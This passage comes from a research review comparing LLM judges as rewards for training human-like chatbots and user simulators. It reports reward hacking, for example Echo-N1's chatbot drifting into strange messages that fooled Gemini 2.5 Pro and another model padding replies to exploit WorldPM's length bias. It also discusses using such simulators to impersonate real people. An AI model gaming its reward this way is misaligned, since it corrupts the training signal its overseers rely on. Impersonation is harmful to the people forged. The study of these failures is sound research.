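- **Length.** Wang's penalty appears to have applied to all the versions trained by reinforcement learning. Gandhi's length reward didn't save the model, so controlling length probably isn't enough when the judge is weak.
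- **The data and the question.** DailyDialog has no record of how a particular speaker writes. Gandhi's annotators also chose the more appropriate reply, while Wang's participants looked for the real user, who may not have written anything very appropriate.

The choice of judge and its instructions seem to have affected the scores a great deal. Gandhi's judge gave its best-trained model about 90% of the available points for similarity, yet people never chose that model's replies. Claude, following Wang's strict instructions, gave versions of the Turing-RL simulator only about 3% to 5% for similarity, yet people chose the simulator's replies at least half the time. DailyDialog's conversations are more predictable, but not nearly enough to explain this gap.

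### Echo-N1 and the limits of a large judge

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that even a leading commercial model does not make a safe judge. The team, at the company NatureSelect, was training a companion chatbot with 32 billion parameters and first asked general-purpose models whether each message came from a person or a machine. When they used such a judge's verdicts as the reward, the reward kept rising while the chatbot's messages became stranger.

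One of these messages dismissed "secular morality", called the reader a hero and a light, and ended by repeating the word "you". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly classified it as human with 95% confidence. Its plausible explanation was that the repetition and broken structure came from a person overcome by emotion, and that a machine would have written something tidier.

The team collected messages like this into a difficult test set. They also trained two judges of their own, starting from human and machine messages. One judge saw only the message, and the other also saw the conversation.

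| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary messages | Accuracy on the difficult messages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Trained judge, message only | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained judge, with conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The low scores in the last column are partly due to the team choosing only messages that a prompted model had already misjudged. The commercial models' low scores on ordinary messages are harder to explain.

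The judge that saw only the message did better in the table but failed in training. The chatbot learned to write natural-sounding sentences that ignored the logic of the conversation, which this judge couldn't check. The team used the other judge, even though it had caught fewer than a third of the difficult messages. To train it to use context, they had included examples in which they replaced the user's last message with one from a different conversation. Accuracy on a fixed set of messages was therefore a poor guide to which judge would work as a reward, much as correlation with human ratings had been for the metrics used to train Blenderbot.

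A second experiment in the same paper shows this even more clearly. It rewarded empathy using WorldPM, a scoring model that chose the better reply 98% of the time on the paper's test set. WorldPM gave longer replies higher scores, and in training the chatbot was soon writing the longest replies allowed. Comparing each reply with a good reference reply delayed the hacking from about 3,000 samples to about 4,000. Replacing WorldPM's continuous score with a yes or no also delayed it. Both changes make a judge's task more like Turing-RL's comparison with a real reply, but neither prevented hacking.

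It is less clear whether the finished chatbot talks more like a person. On the human-likeness part of CharacterEval, a role-playing benchmark, it scored 3.12, up from the original model's 2.85. Imitation training alone had already raised the score to 3.08, so the trained judge added only 0.04.

### Later tests

No direct replication of either 2026 result seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest work is a comparison Gul and colleagues published in October while developing their retrained discriminator. They trained two versions of their simulated user, each with a different LLM judge. One judge rated a conversation's naturalness from 1 to 5, and the other chose between the simulated conversation and the real one, as in Turing-RL.

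Conversations fooled at least one of Gul's three detectors 14.0% of the time with the judge that rated one conversation, 24.5% with the judge that chose between two, and 42.0% with no reward for naturalness. Choosing worked better than rating, as Wang's theory would predict, but both judges made the conversations easier to detect, as Gandhi's results would suggest. All of these simulators had first learned to imitate users, so that training isn't enough to prevent a judge's reward from making conversations less natural.

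The comparison isn't a full test of Turing-RL. The judge assessed whole conversations without earlier messages from the same user, and the reward was the win rate, apparently without a cap. The simulators also received task rewards. Most importantly, the detectors were classifiers, which often detect differences that people miss. Nobody has published a similar test of Turing-RL's simulator, and it might do just as badly. People rated HumanLM, whose similarity score Wang's team adapted, the most human-like in its own study, but when Gul's team tested a version trained on opinions, only 1.4% of its conversations passed. The test was harsh because it used a different kind of data from what the model had trained on, but it shows that people and classifiers can disagree this much.

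*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) extends Turing-RL to questions in mathematics, programming, database queries and common sense. A small model answered the questions, and a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, estimated the probability that it had written each answer itself. The reward was the logarithm of that probability. The small model was trained without reference answers, yet its accuracy on new questions rose by 5.4 to 13.0 percentage points, depending on the subject.

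This worked because the stronger model was more likely to claim correct answers as its own. Changing whether an answer was correct affected the reward much more than changing its format did. The experiment shows that asking who wrote a text can produce a useful reward. It doesn't test whether the rewarded text sounds human, since the trained model was imitating another language model, which was also the judge. The answer keys would have revealed any hacking that left the model no better at the task, but human conversation has no answer key to check against.

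### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A fair comparison would train five models from the same starting point, on the same conversations and with the same length penalty. Four would learn from a judge's reward, one for each combination of judge size (small or large) and reward type (a similarity score or a choice between two replies). The fifth would use Gandhi's complete log-probability method. If the judge's ability explains the disagreement, both reward types should fail with the small judge and work with the large one. If Wang's team is right about matching, choosing between replies should beat scoring similarity with either judge. Repeating the runs from a model that hadn't first learned to imitate people would show how much protection that stage gives, and removing the cap would show whether it does more than limit overshooting.

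The same people would then have to judge all five models by picking out the real reply. Wang's human test cost about 80 cents per judgement. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes 1,560 judgements per model, so the test would cost roughly $6,200 for all five. A new discriminator, trained separately on each finished model, would detect differences that people miss. The log-probability of real replies would too, but the researchers couldn't rely on it alone because one of the five models would have been trained on it.

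I suspect that the large judges would clearly beat the small ones, and that log-probability would still do best on variety. Gul's results make me less confident that any fixed judge would hold up against a new discriminator.

### The risk of impersonation

A simulator that learns to be indistinguishable from a particular person can also be used to impersonate them. Wang and colleagues warn that such simulators could be used to fabricate messages from real people or commit fraud on a large scale. Turing-RL's simulator needs only a few of a person's earlier conversations, and many people have posted far more than that in public. The researchers used public data or data from people who had consented, and intend their simulators for studying people in aggregate.

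They recommend watermarking the text and developing better detectors. A watermark helps only if the person running the simulator leaves it in place, which a fraudster wouldn't do. Detectors are more likely to help, since Gul's team could still recognise their own simulator by training a new classifier on its conversations. But that classifier was trained on thousands of examples of the simulator's writing, and the recipient of a forged message may have only one.
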